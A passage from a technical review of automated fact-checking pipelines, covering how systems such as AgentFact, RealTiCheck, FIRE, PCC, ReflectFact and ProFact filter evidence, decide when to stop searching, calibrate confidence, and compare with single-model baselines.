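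Qwen3-32B, from 2025, did better. With the evidence at the same depth, it scored between 70% and 77%, depending on prompt length, compared with 85% when given only the evidence. Newer models may need filtering even less. But there is still reason to filter real search results first, because they concern the right subject and some of them are wrong, which makes them harder to ignore than an article about llamas.

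### Four questions about a passage

| Filter | Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance filter | Is the passage relevant to the query? | the passage and the query |
| Source filter | Is the source reliable? | the publisher or web address |
| Image filter | Does the retrieved image show the same thing? | the two pictures |
| Plan filter | Does the passage help the current step of the plan? | the passage, the plan and the reasoning so far |

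AgentFact has a version of all four. Most relevance filters make a yes-or-no decision, which *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) criticizes for grouping partly relevant passages with useless ones.

A source filter needs only a URL, so it can run before the system downloads any pages. The browser extension in *Verify as You Go* (2026) drops search results from low-credibility sites and extracts text only from the others. AgentFact keeps low-credibility sources but labels them, leaving the reasoner to decide whether to use them.

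Researchers also filter sources to prevent leakage. AgentFact discards fact-checking sites by address, while *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) keeps the fact-check and has GPT-4o-mini delete every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict. This removes less text, but a journalist still chose the remaining evidence in order to reach that verdict.

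AgentFact's image filter keeps both near-identical copies and other pictures of the same event. Xu and colleagues treat the copies as stronger evidence, and the other pictures help only if the dates match.

Only the plan filter depends on the current task. The other three give the same result for a passage, with a given query or picture, at every stage of the check. Suppose that in the invented Talbeck case the first round of searches had found a page reporting that the town removed its fountain in 2019. That would prove that a photograph of a bus beside the fountain could not date from 2024. But the first plan concerned the dam and the floods, so a plan filter would probably have discarded the page. The page becomes valuable in the second round, when the plan turns to the date of the photograph, but AgentFact's loop, as described, does not go back to discarded passages.

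The idea behind the plan filter predates these agents. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Relevance to Utility*, argued that a retriever should look for passages that help the verifier, which are not always the ones most relevant to the claim. They trained a retriever using the gap between the verifier's performance with the retrieved evidence and with the correct evidence. This training requires claims whose answers are known, whereas AgentFact's temporary reasoner has to judge usefulness during the check, without the answer. The reasoner's measured contribution of 2.9 points may be due to chance.

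### What two filters added to RealTiCheck

Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, measured two of these filters separately and together. Their system, RealTiCheck, searches the web for news about a claim, uses language models for narrow reading tasks, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. It is meant for claims less than a day old, when evidence is scarce and still changing. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmarks.

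Filtering evidence by source, to keep only mainstream news, improved macro-F1 by 5.9%. Keeping only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and using both filters improved it by 19.1%. Assuming the 0.81 is the score with both filters, the unfiltered system scored about 0.68 if these gains are relative, or about 0.62 if they are percentage points.

The relevance filter therefore produced more than twice the gain of the source filter. The two separate gains sum to 20.6%, close to the 19.1% gain from using both, so the filters seem to correct mostly different errors. But a system that already removes irrelevant documents gains only about four more points from checking who published them.

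The source filter, which admits only mainstream news, might do worse outside a benchmark. Newspapers tend to have covered the claims that fact-checkers write up, so the filter loses little evidence on a benchmark. But it could leave the system with no evidence about a local rumour, such as one about a village school.

### Counting the articles that agree

After filtering, RealTiCheck has to turn several articles into one verdict. Arya and colleagues were surprised to find that setting a threshold for the share of supporting evidence a claim needs often worked better than a majority vote, which calls the claim supported if more than half of the articles support it.

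A majority vote is a threshold fixed at 50%, and there is no particular reason why 50% should be right. Take a true claim that a minister resigned over a building contract. Of ten relevant articles, three report this, while the other seven describe the contract or discuss possible successors. None of the seven contradicts the claim, but if they count as not supporting it, a majority vote rejects it by seven to three, whereas a threshold of 25% accepts it. This is probably why majority voting did badly. The right threshold would also depend on the relevance filter, because a stricter filter would remove some of the seven articles and raise the share that support the claim.

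The operator can also adjust the threshold to favour precision or recall. On the recent claims that professional fact-checkers judged for the study, a threshold of 75% gave a precision of 0.88 on supported claims, meaning that 88% of the claims labelled supported were labelled correctly. A threshold of 25% balanced precision and recall better, with an F1 of 0.83. Arya and colleagues suggest favouring precision in routine work and recall during high-stakes events.

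Both rules count articles rather than independent sources, so five reprints of one agency report count as five votes, and a relevance filter keeps all five.

### Ratings for publishers

*Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025) gives the source filter a larger role. Its pipeline has four agents, which split the claim into parts, write search queries, collect evidence and give a verdict. For each query, the system looks up the publishers of the top ten results in Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a site where human raters grade news outlets. It keeps publishers that MBFC rates "mostly factual" or better and places near the political centre, along with those MBFC calls "pro-science". It excludes outlets rated plainly left or right, apparently even when MBFC rates their reporting as accurate.

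Many sites have no MBFC rating. For these, the system gives more credit to addresses ending in .edu, .gov or .org and to long-established sites. For scientific claims, it favours sources that appear in Google Scholar or PubMed.

For each query, the system then uses a browser-control tool to load the full text of the highest-ranked credible page. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model that accepts very long inputs, picks out the passages relevant to the part of the claim being checked. Earlier systems often relied on search-result snippets, which leave out the context. Reading one page per query depends on the top credible result being the right one, so it helps to have several queries. On HOVER's two-article claims, going from one query per part to three raised macro-F1 from 0.472 to 0.600, but with five it fell to 0.538, which Trinh and colleagues attribute to redundant or noisy queries.

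More than 86% of links passed the filter on FEVEROUS and on SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims, but on HOVER only 9.6% passed for two-article claims and 15.8% for three-article claims. Trinh and colleagues conclude that complex claims lead to more unreliable sources. That conclusion doesn't fit well with two facts: fewer links passed for HOVER's simpler claims than for its more complex ones, and FEVEROUS also takes its claims from Wikipedia. Gaps in MBFC's ratings could explain the numbers equally well. MBFC mainly covers news publishers, while a claim about a ghost town in Ohio leads to local history and reference sites. Trinh and colleagues list MBFC's thin coverage of international and specialist sources as a limitation.

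Losing nine links in ten matters more because the system has only two labels and returns "not supported" when reliable evidence is contradictory or insufficient. A true claim whose only good sources are unrated will therefore be labeled "not supported".

With GPT-4o-mini, the pipeline scored a macro-F1 of 0.617 on three-article claims. FOLK, an earlier system that reads snippets and does not check sources, scored 0.501 with the same model. On two-article claims, the pipeline scored 0.600 and FOLK 0.595. Trinh and colleagues count six wins in seven comparisons, but in their results a simpler search method beat the pipeline on numerical claims, 0.553 to 0.548, so the correct count is five. They sampled only 100 claims from each dataset, so gaps of a few points mean little. They also did not test the pipeline without the source filter or without full-page reading, so the gain on three-article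 claims cannot be attributed to either.

### Twenty passages, one of them decisive

An invented example shows what a filter can gain and lose. The claim is that Ostley County halved its spending on road repairs in 2024, and a search returns 20 passages. Sixteen are useless, such as notices of road closures and another county's budget. Four are relevant:

- A newspaper reports that the road maintenance budget fell from 8 million to 4 million.
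- A council press release gives the same figures.
- A broadcaster interviews a drivers' group about the cut.
- Minutes of the council's finance committee, which a residents' group has put on its own website, record that the missing 4 million went into a new "winter resilience fund" that pays for the same resurfacing work.

The minutes are decisive because they show that total spending did not change. The relevance filter keeps all four relevant passages but also four useless ones. The source filter then removes most of the useless ones, but it also removes the minutes, because the residents' group has no rating.

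| Stage | Passages | Relevant | Share relevant | Minutes kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 20 | 4 | 20% | yes |
| After the relevance filter | 8 | 4 | 50% | yes |
| After the relevance filter and the source filter | 4 | 3 | 75% | no |
| Passages that pass at least one filter | 11 | 4 | 36% | yes |

Each step increased the share of relevant material, which is the usual measure of a filter. The reasoner now has three relevant passages that agree, and it will probably return "supported" with high confidence. Nothing in its input indicates that a better document existed. Without a filter, it would have had the minutes, though it might have overlooked them among the other 19 passages.

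Each added filter raises the risk of discarding the decisive passage. If each filter keeps it 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two in series keep it 81% of the time. The mistakes may not be independent, because an oddly worded document on an obscure site is likely to fail several filters. In that case, fewer claims lose their decisive passage overall, but the affected claims are those that depend on a single unusual page. AgentFact scored worst on claims for which human fact-checkers had cited only four to six pieces of evidence, which is consistent with this but could have other explanations.

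One remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to keep any passage that passes either filter. That row assumes that the source filter alone would admit four useless passages, one of which the relevance filter also admitted. The reasoner gets the minutes but has to read nearly three times as much as when the filters run in series. Another option is to keep every passage but sort them so that the most promising are at the start or end of the prompt, where the models that Bernardelle and colleagues tested used evidence best.

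A final accuracy score does not show whether the search missed a page or a filter discarded it. A developer can find such losses only by recording what each stage received and passed on. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) saves the packet of evidence behind every verdict, then traces the annotators' evidence from the pool of candidates to the packet and on to the verdict.

### How filters go wrong

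Ostley's minutes were the only counter-evidence, a kind that filters are especially prone to losing and that is often scarce to begin with. Venktesh and Setty note in *FactIR* that retrieval methods may favour documents that address the claim directly or lean towards supporting it. AgentFact's plan filter could make this worse, because the temporary reasoner passes on the evidence that supports its own reasoning. If two of its first three items point towards "true", it may not pass on the dissenting one, and the cumulative reasoner would never weigh it.

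Keeping evidence on both sides of a claim is not enough. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) tested language models on claims where sources of differing credibility disagreed. The models did poorly and sometimes gave answers that did not reflect the evidence they were given. Adding background on each outlet helped, though accuracy remained low. This favours labelling doubtful sources over deleting them, provided the model judging the claim uses the labels.

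A source filter can also judge evidence by the source's name rather than its content. A reliable newspaper may quote a politician's false figure to dispute it. If the retriever keeps the quotation and drops the rebuttal, a filter that has already approved the newspaper will let the false figure through. An address ending in .org proves little, since anyone can register one. A filter that looked up "Le Point" would have approved the false story that Meta AI wrongly attributed to that magazine in NPR's test. People can also plant web pages that mislead such systems. Conversely, a filter could reject genuine evidence such as the Ostley minutes, a council record on a site that no rater had heard of.

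Some passages get through the filter only because they resemble the claim. When AgentFact checked a photograph said to show 26 "corrupt politicians" awaiting execution in China, it correctly answered "false". But its evidence consisted of a Getty Images results page for death row inmates and a Human Rights Watch text about China's anti-corruption campaign. Both are related to the claim's subject, but neither identifies the photograph. The original caption, which does identify it, was also on Getty's site.

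Filtering errors are hardest to detect when the filter relies on the same mistaken knowledge as its model. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) includes a prompt for a filter called TACS-LR. The prompt gives a model a question and some evidence and tells it to remove any sentence it judges incorrect. The model can check each sentence only against the other sentences and its own memory, so if its memory is wrong, it deletes the correction. GPT-4o-mini judged many of RW-Post's false claims true from memory, so a filter like this built on it could remove the evidence that refutes them.

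AgentFact's filters do not judge truth in this way, but GPT-4o-mini reads the evidence at every stage, so if it misunderstands something when filtering, it is likely to do so again when giving the verdict. Using another company's model for one of the steps might help. A fixed list of publishers might too, since its gaps at least don't depend on what the model treats as true.

Checks that run after the verdict can fail too. In one case from *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise*, the search had found all the reference evidence, and the judging model answered "supported". A validation step then found no passage supporting that answer and wrongly changed it to "not enough information". The step correctly flagged the verdict as doubtful, but it could only withdraw the verdict, not make the model reread the evidence.

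## When should the system search again, and when should it stop?

When a verdict is doubtful, a system can search again. Stopping too early risks a verdict based on one-sided evidence, while searching too long costs money and can bring in passages that mislead the model. AgentFact bases this decision on its model's rating of its own confidence. Other systems have the model choose at each step between answering and searching, or calculate a score from the model's output.

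### Can a model rate its own certainty?

A self-reported confidence score is useful only if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when models with 3 to 9 billion parameters are asked to state their confidence as a percentage, they give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the problem to a small group of model components that produce the stated figure largely independently of whether the answer is correct.

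Larger models also overrate themselves. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, measured this with the expected calibration error. One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|I_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{Acc}(m)-\text{Conf}(m)\bigr|$$

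Here $I_m$ is the set of answers in band $m$. A model that states 95% confidence on every claim and gets 60% right has an error of 0.35. GPT-4o-mini, the model inside AgentFact, had an error between 0.34 and 0.39 on three test sets when it judged claims from memory. In AgentFact, the model instead rates its confidence from 1 to 5 after reading evidence, but a stopping rule that relies on GPT-4o-mini's self-reported confidence probably still ends many searches on a wrong verdict.

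### One decision at each step

Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, merged the verdict and the search decision into one model call. At each step, the model reads the claim and the evidence so far, then either answers or writes one search query:

$$\text{next step}=\begin{cases}\text{answer } a & \text{if } c, E \text{ and } k \text{ together allow a confident verdict}\\ \text{search with } q & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

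Here $c$ is the claim, $E$ the evidence, $k$ the model's own knowledge, $a$ a final answer of true or false, and $q$ a query. FIRE adds the search results to $E$ and asks the model again. Since $E$ is empty at the start, the model can answer from memory without searching. After a maximum number of searches, FIRE uses a different prompt that forces an answer.

FIRE's prompt instructs the model to answer if the evidence allows a confident decision, but doesn't request a confidence figure. Models tended to repeat their queries, even when told to look for something new, so FIRE stops if two consecutive queries or sets of results are nearly identical. On a development set of 631 claims, this rule cut search spending from $0.44 to $0.29 without lowering F1.

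The main result, from 2024, is that FIRE cut model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5, on average, compared with three earlier systems. The table gives the costs of checking 559 claims with GPT-4o-mini, and macro-F1 averaged over the three test sets.

| System | Model cost | Search cost | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool (2023) | $1.49 | $3.67 | 0.63 |
| Factcheck-GPT (2024) | $1.28 | not reported | 0.66 |
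| SAFE (2024) | $0.43 | $2.93 | 0.70 |
| FIRE | $0.14 | $0.20 | 0.71 |
| FIRE without search | $0.11 | none | 0.67 |

How much FIRE saves depends on the competing system and the underlying model. SAFE, the closest competitor, cost only three times as much as FIRE in model calls. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o-mini, the average savings fell to a factor of about five for both model and search costs.

FIRE could search so little because the test sets consist mostly of common knowledge, such as facts stated in chatbot-written text. GPT-4o-mini answering from memory came within 0.04 of the full system (last row). Forcing at least one search per claim nearly doubled search spending without improving the scores. Such savings would not be possible on news claims from after a model's knowledge cutoff.

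The decision to search also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini not to write out its reasoning, its confidence in its answers fell and its searches cost $0.59 instead of $0.20 for the same claims. Of the 135 wrong verdicts they examined by hand, 44 were due to faulty test items and 16 to errors in the model's recall.

Newer models still stop too soon. Usmanova and colleagues built a loop like FIRE's with Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, and ran it on the same 63 AVeriTeC claims. The model read three passages, then either gave a verdict or ran a second search, which returned eight. Accuracy was 47.6%, up from 38.1% with a single search but still far below the 81.0% that Opus reached with no evidence. The model ran a second search on only 16 claims but got 33 wrong, so at least 17 of its errors were on claims where it gave a verdict after three passages.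 On the climate posts of ClimateCheck, the loop got two fewer claims right out of 55 than a single search did.

In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case when they ran FIRE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 85 claims about short-lived states of atomic nuclei. FIRE was right on 8%, abstained on 12% and was wrong on the other 80%. Only eight of the claims are false, so most of the errors came from rejecting true claims. The model probably found no direct support in its searches and treated that as refutation.

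### Routing by certainty and consistency

Wang and colleagues replaced the model's stated confidence with two measurements, made before any search. The first, certainty, comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible first tokens of its verdict:

$$\tau(c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the two likeliest tokens give the same verdict}\\ |p_T-p_F| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$p_T$ is the total probability of all tokens that mean "true", and $p_F$ is the same for "false". If the most likely tokens are "True" and "False", with $p_T = 0.7$ and $p_F = 0.3$, certainty is 0.4.

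The second, consistency, tests whether the model's account of the facts changes when it is told what to assume. It writes $K$ explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and $K$ on the assumption that it is false. A separate language-inference model then estimates the probability $\phi$ that one explanation contradicts another:

$$\gamma(c)=1-\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\phi(r_i^+,r_j^-)+\phi(r_j^-,r_i^+)}{2}$$

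For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that knows the capital is Canberra will write that in both cases. Its explanations agree, so $\gamma$ is close to 1.

Two thresholds, which Wang and colleagues set by looking at how the scores were distributed, sort each claim into one of four routes.

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | answers from memory, with no search |
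| high | low | searches for the point on which the explanations conflict most |
| low | high | has the model name the missing information, then searches for it |
| low | low | runs a deep search, with repeated queries and revisions |

Both measures can be misleadingly high. Suppose the four most likely tokens are "True" at 0.28, "true" at 0.26, "False" at 0.24 and "false" at 0.22. The totals are 0.54 for true and 0.46 for false, so the model is nearly undecided, but the formula gives the maximum certainty of 1 because the top two tokens agree. Consistency is high whenever the explanations do not conflict, even if they are vague. If both problems affect the same claim, the system would skip the search.

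The table compares macro-F1 for FIRE and the routing system, which Wang and colleagues call PCC. The HOVER claims are the hardest kind, requiring facts from four articles.

| Model | System | SciFact | FELM-WK | HOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | FIRE | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| | PCC | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | FIRE | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| | PCC | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
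| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | FIRE | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| | PCC | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

PCC did at least as well in every comparison. But with fewer than 200 claims from SciFact and from HOVER, gains of 0.03 or 0.04 could easily be chance. In another test, Wang and colleagues kept FIRE's search module and replaced only its confidence signal. PCC still did better, which is stronger evidence that the signal itself helps.

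Combining stated confidence with consistency may be unnecessary. The combined score had a lower calibration error than stated confidence alone in all 15 pairings of model and test set, but consistency alone had the lowest error in nine of them and the combined score in only five. The combined score still had a calibration error of 0.30 for GPT-4o on HOVER.

The best search for each route is also unclear. When the model was certain but inconsistent, a targeted search beat a deep one on all three test sets, by up to 0.12. For claims where it was uncertain but consistent, the paper's text favours deep search, but its table shows targeted search ahead on two of the three sets.

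Wang and colleagues present PCC as more efficient, but they report neither the number of searches nor the costs. The system must also generate several explanations before it can decide that a claim needs no search, so the net saving is unknown. It also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

### Seven rules in the same loop

A fair comparison of stopping rules changes the rule and nothing else. Ai and colleagues did this on 200 scientific claims about topics such as gene regulation and planets around other stars. Their system, ProClaim, searches research papers and records the relevant facts, with their sources, in a file outside the model's context. A judge then scores the record $s_t$ for the claim $c$ from 0 to 1, and the search ends when

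$$J(c,s_t)\ge 0.8$$

or after four rounds. Sonnet 4.6 ran the search in every version. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match those of expert-curated databases, averaged over five sets of 40 claims, as is the number of calls to the judge.

| Stopping rule | Agreement | Calls to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Told to use all four rounds | 0.65 | 3.1 |
| Judge always returns "continue" | 0.69 | 2.9 |
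| Random signal | 0.70 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B as judge | 0.68 | 2.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.76 | 2.3 |
| Small trained judge | 0.77 | 2.7 |

The small trained judge is a simple neural network that takes as input ten numbers describing the record, such as how closely the papers match the claim and how many seem to support or contradict it. It was trained on a different set of scientific claims. It beats the instruction to use all four rounds by a statistically significant margin, but it beats Sonnet by about three claims.

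A random signal did slightly better as judge than a 9-billion-parameter model, so a weak judge may be of little use. The "four rounds" rule was only an instruction, and the agent often stopped earlier, so the experiment does not show how a strictly enforced number of rounds would perform.

Instructions are generally a poor way to control when an agent stops searching. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that question-answering agents rarely use their own judgments of the evidence to decide when to stop. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to answer without evidence, it stopped earlier regardless of what it had found. Agents that were told their search budget kept searching until they reached it. On several models, these agents still answered at least as many questions correctly as agents with a stopping rule enforced by the program, so a good final score doesn't prove that an agent stopped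 for a good reason.

A stopping rule enforced by the program can check the evidence or the answer. *HALT* (2026), also designed for question answering, lists the facts that an answer requires and stops once the evidence matches each of them. In the invented Talbeck case, such a rule would have kept the system searching until it found a date for the photograph. But if the list is incomplete, the search can end too early, as it could for the claim about falling US greenhouse emissions if the list omitted the 2018 rise. *TASR* (2026) uses no list, but adds one passage at a time and stops when the model repeats its previous answer and the probability margin behind that answer exceeds 0.25. Repetition takes little computation to detect, but a model may also repeat its answer because it ignores new evidence.

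Most of these rules assume that enough searching will settle the question. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) uses separate stopping conditions for when the evidence is sufficient and when further searching is unlikely to resolve the question. A fact-checker needs both, because "not enough evidence" is a proper verdict for a claim that is only an hour old.

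### When more searching cannot help

Searching again can correct a verdict only if missing evidence caused the error. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* tested this with Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model from 2026, on 293 claims. In the first test, each collection was so small that one search almost always found the annotators' evidence. The table shows accuracy for a single search and for four methods that let the model search again.

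| Method | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 1.0–1.1 | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Model asks for more if unsatisfied | 2.1–2.5 | 81.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| List of questions, then follow-ups | 4.4–4.6 | 81.0% | 69.9% | 64.0% |
| Each answer feeds the next question | 7.9–9.8 | 67.0% | 51.6% | 45.0% |
| Agent chooses its own tools | 4.3–7.2 | 80.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% |

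More searching could hardly help here, because the single search had already found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence. The second test used full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the adaptive methods tested there recovered the lost accuracy. With about 100 claims per set, the experiment could have missed a gain of several points, and a stronger model might use extra searches better.

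The worst method was also the longest chain, in which every step depends on the previous one. Errors compound along such a chain as they do across the parts of a split claim. If four steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right only about 66% of the time. For all four to be right 90% of the time, each would have to be right about 97% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because errors are unlikely to be independent when one model performs every step, and because sound steps can lead to a wrong verdict and faulty steps to a correct one by luck.

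In *CAAFC* (2026), a pipeline that checks and corrects claims, irrelevant search results are easier to detect than the model's own errors. Irrelevant results lead to the label "unverifiable" and an explanation that the evidence does not fit. If the model misreads a claim while splitting it, or misinterprets good evidence, the error carries into the verdict and nothing in the output reveals it.

Adding checks can also create errors. Besides the searches, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* tested rules that change a verdict to "not enough information" when the model's cited passages do not support it. With the single search, 34 claims that were clearly true or false ended up with that label, and 33 of them had complete evidence. Of those 33, the model itself had given the label in 15 cases, and the rules had overridden a definite verdict in 18. On AVeriTeC, the rules lowered accuracy by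 six points.

### Checking each intermediate answer

*ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checks the steps instead of the verdict. To show the danger of an unchecked step, the paper uses a claim that mentions "a 2017 American black comedy crime film". An agent asked to identify the film replaces the description with its title, *War Dogs*. This completes the agent's task but deletes the year, which was wrong and would have helped to refute the claim.

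ReflectFact first identifies the people and things that a claim describes without naming, then splits the claim into questions, answers each from the evidence, and combines the answers. It applies one of two checks, depending on the step.

ReflectFact's first check applies to steps that answer a question from evidence. The model answers the question again without the evidence. If the answers differ, the evidence must have influenced the first one. If they match, the model may have ignored the evidence and repeated what it had learned in training, so ReflectFact makes it answer once more while quoting the supporting passage. But the answers should also match when what the model learned is correct, so the check must often repeat work that was fine.

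The second check is for steps that transform text, such as replacing a description with a name. The model receives the step's input $x$ and output $o$, learns that this is part of a fact-check, and has to report any inconsistency. If $F$ is the original step and $V$ the check, the final output is

$$\hat{o}=\begin{cases}o & \text{if } V(x,o)=\text{consistent}\\ F(x\mid V(x,o)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

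so the system redoes a faulty step with the objection in view. In the *War Dogs* case, this check should notice that the year has disappeared.

Zhao and colleagues ran the system on GPT-4o-mini and gave it the correct evidence, so the scores measure reading and reasoning without search. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100, grouped by the number of articles needed (HOVER) or the number of reasoning steps (EX-FEVER, another set of Wikipedia-based claims).

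| Version | HOVER, 2 | HOVER, 3 | HOVER, 4 | EX-FEVER, 2 | EX-FEVER, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one call | 76.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 80.1 | 72.1 |
| ReflectFact | 83.3 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 86.7 | 80.6 |
| Without the check for repeated beliefs | 82.7 | 76.0 | 72.6 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Without the check for faulty steps | 80.7 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 84.0 | 76.7 |

ReflectFact beat the best earlier system by 3.3 points on HOVER and 2.8 on EX-FEVER. The check for faulty steps added 2.6 to 3.9 points, with larger gains on longer claims, as one would expect if errors accumulate from step to step. The check for repeated beliefs added about a point on HOVER and about 2.5 on EX-FEVER.

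The checks catch only some errors, partly because the same model makes and checks each answer. Zhao and colleagues examined 40 wrong verdicts and traced 33 to the stage that splits the claim and answers the questions. In most of these, the model had invented facts even though it had the correct evidence.

### Training one model on the whole sequence

ReflectFact corrects a model's steps from outside. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, instead train one model on the entire fact-check, so that it can learn which questions and searches lead to correct verdicts. Their system, ProFact, writes up to five questions, searches AVeriTeC's knowledge store for each one until it decides to answer, and then gives a verdict. It has at most 12 steps per claim.

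The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. For each claim, ProFact makes eight attempts, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. A reward for the verdict alone would reveal that an attempt failed but not which stage was at fault, so each stage has its own:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}\text{Match}(\hat{Q},Q^*) & \text{questions}\\ \text{Match}(\hat{H},H^*) & \text{questions with answers}\\ 1 \text{ if the label is right, otherwise } 0 & \text{verdict}\end{cases}$$

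$Q^*$ and $H^*$ are the annotators' questions and question-answer pairs, and Match is the METEOR word-matching score that the original AVeriTeC evaluation uses. Suppose one attempt scores 0.45 for its questions, 0.30 for its answers and 1 for a correct verdict, a total of 1.75. Another scores 0.50 for its questions and 0.35 for its answers but gets the verdict wrong, so its total is 0.85. The verdict affects the total most, but if all eight attempts get it wrong, the one with the best questions and answers still scores highest.

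The table shows accuracy before the slash and the AVeriTeC score after it. The AVeriTeC score credits a verdict only if the evidence passes the matching threshold. All results are for the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set. InFact is the fixed six-stage workflow that won the 2024 competition with a proprietary model. HerO, also from 2024, uses imaginary fact-checking articles to search and a separately trained model to give the verdict.

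| Backbone model | InFact | HerO | ProFact | ProFact, verdict reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (2024) | 14.8 / 8.5 | 61.0 / 43.4 | 68.8 / 47.8 | 64.6 / 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 37.7 / 23.7 | 67.8 / 42.8 | 70.2 / 48.0 | 62.8 / 31.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 56.9 / 45.3 | 68.2 / 43.6 | 69.6 / 46.2 | 66.0 / 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 55.1 / 31.5 | 69.2 / 44.4 | 70.3 / 46.4 | 64.2 / 35.4 |

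InFact scores 14.8% with the 3-billion-parameter model, below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four labels, so random mistakes cannot explain the result. The small model may have produced unusable output or fallen back on a rare label, but Yang and colleagues do not say which. Either way, a workflow written for a strong model can fail badly with a weak one. HerO scores 61.0% with the same model, which is no better than always answering "refuted".

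With only the verdict reward, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, and its AVeriTeC score from 47.8 to 34.4. The score fell much further partly because the stage rewards use the same word matching as the score. Training on them teaches the model to phrase its questions and answers as the annotators did, which may not mean it finds better evidence. Accuracy fell by between 3.6 and 7.4 points across the four models, which is more reliable evidence that the stage rewards improve fact-checking.

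ProFact's lead over HerO shrinks from 7.8 points of accuracy with the smallest model to 1.1 points, or about five claims, with the largest. It is clearly more efficient than InFact, though. With the smallest model, it took 7 seconds per claim against InFact's 16 and read about an eighth as much text, partly because it clears the search results from its context after each question. Yang and colleagues do not report results for the ProFact workflow before training, so we cannot tell how much of this saving came from the model learning when to stop.

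## Do pipelines beat a single model?

Pipelines beat a single model by a wide margin when the single model must answer from memory about recent events, but by much less when both read the same evidence. In a 2025 competition with fixed hardware, a system that made one model call per claim beat systems that made many. Published comparisons mix these situations, so a score means little unless the reader knows what evidence the single model was given.

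### GPT-4o on AVeriTeC

Chen and colleagues compare SkillCheck with four other ways of using GPT-4o (2024) on AVeriTeC's development set.

| Method | Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a verdict | none | 62.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then a verdict | none | 61.0% |
| DebateCV: two agents argue, a third decides | retrieved passages | 65.4% |
| DEFAME | its own searches of the knowledge store | 70.8% |
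| SkillCheck: DEFAME plus a newsroom's procedures | its own searches of the knowledge store | 74.8% |

Chen and colleagues describe the plain request as containing both claim and evidence, but they copied its score and the step-by-step score from Braun and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o with only its own knowledge. The 12.7-point gap between the plain request and SkillCheck therefore combines the effects of having any evidence, searching in rounds, and following AFP's procedures. The 4.0-point gap between DEFAME and SkillCheck is easier to interpret because both systems used the same model and store.

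Answering "refuted" every time would score 61.0% on this set, so GPT-4o without evidence was about as accurate as a program that reads nothing.

GPT-4o's closed-book score also varies widely between papers. Without evidence, it scored 62.1% for Braun and colleagues, 53.2% in *ClaimCheck*, and 34.4% for He and colleagues, who built DebateCV. A likely reason is that some prompts let the model answer "not enough evidence" more readily than others, though that label fits only 7% of the claims. Braun and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose it more often than DEFAME did on this set. DEFAME's lead over GPT-4o therefore ranges from 8 to 36 points, depending on the baseline.

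### DEFAME's loop

DEFAME builds up a written report on the claim, and the model rereads that report at every stage:

1. **Plan.** The model proposes a few actions. It can search the web, search for images by caption, run a reverse image search, or ask a geolocation tool which countries a photograph might show. The report lists earlier actions, so the model can avoid repeating them.
2. **Execute.** Each search returns up to three pages, and a scraper downloads their text and pictures.
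3. **Summarise.** The model condenses each result into the report, or returns "NONE" if the result does not help.
4. **Develop.** It reasons through the claim step by step and marks missing information as incomplete.
5. **Judge.** It picks a verdict.
6. **Justify.** It writes a short explanation with links.

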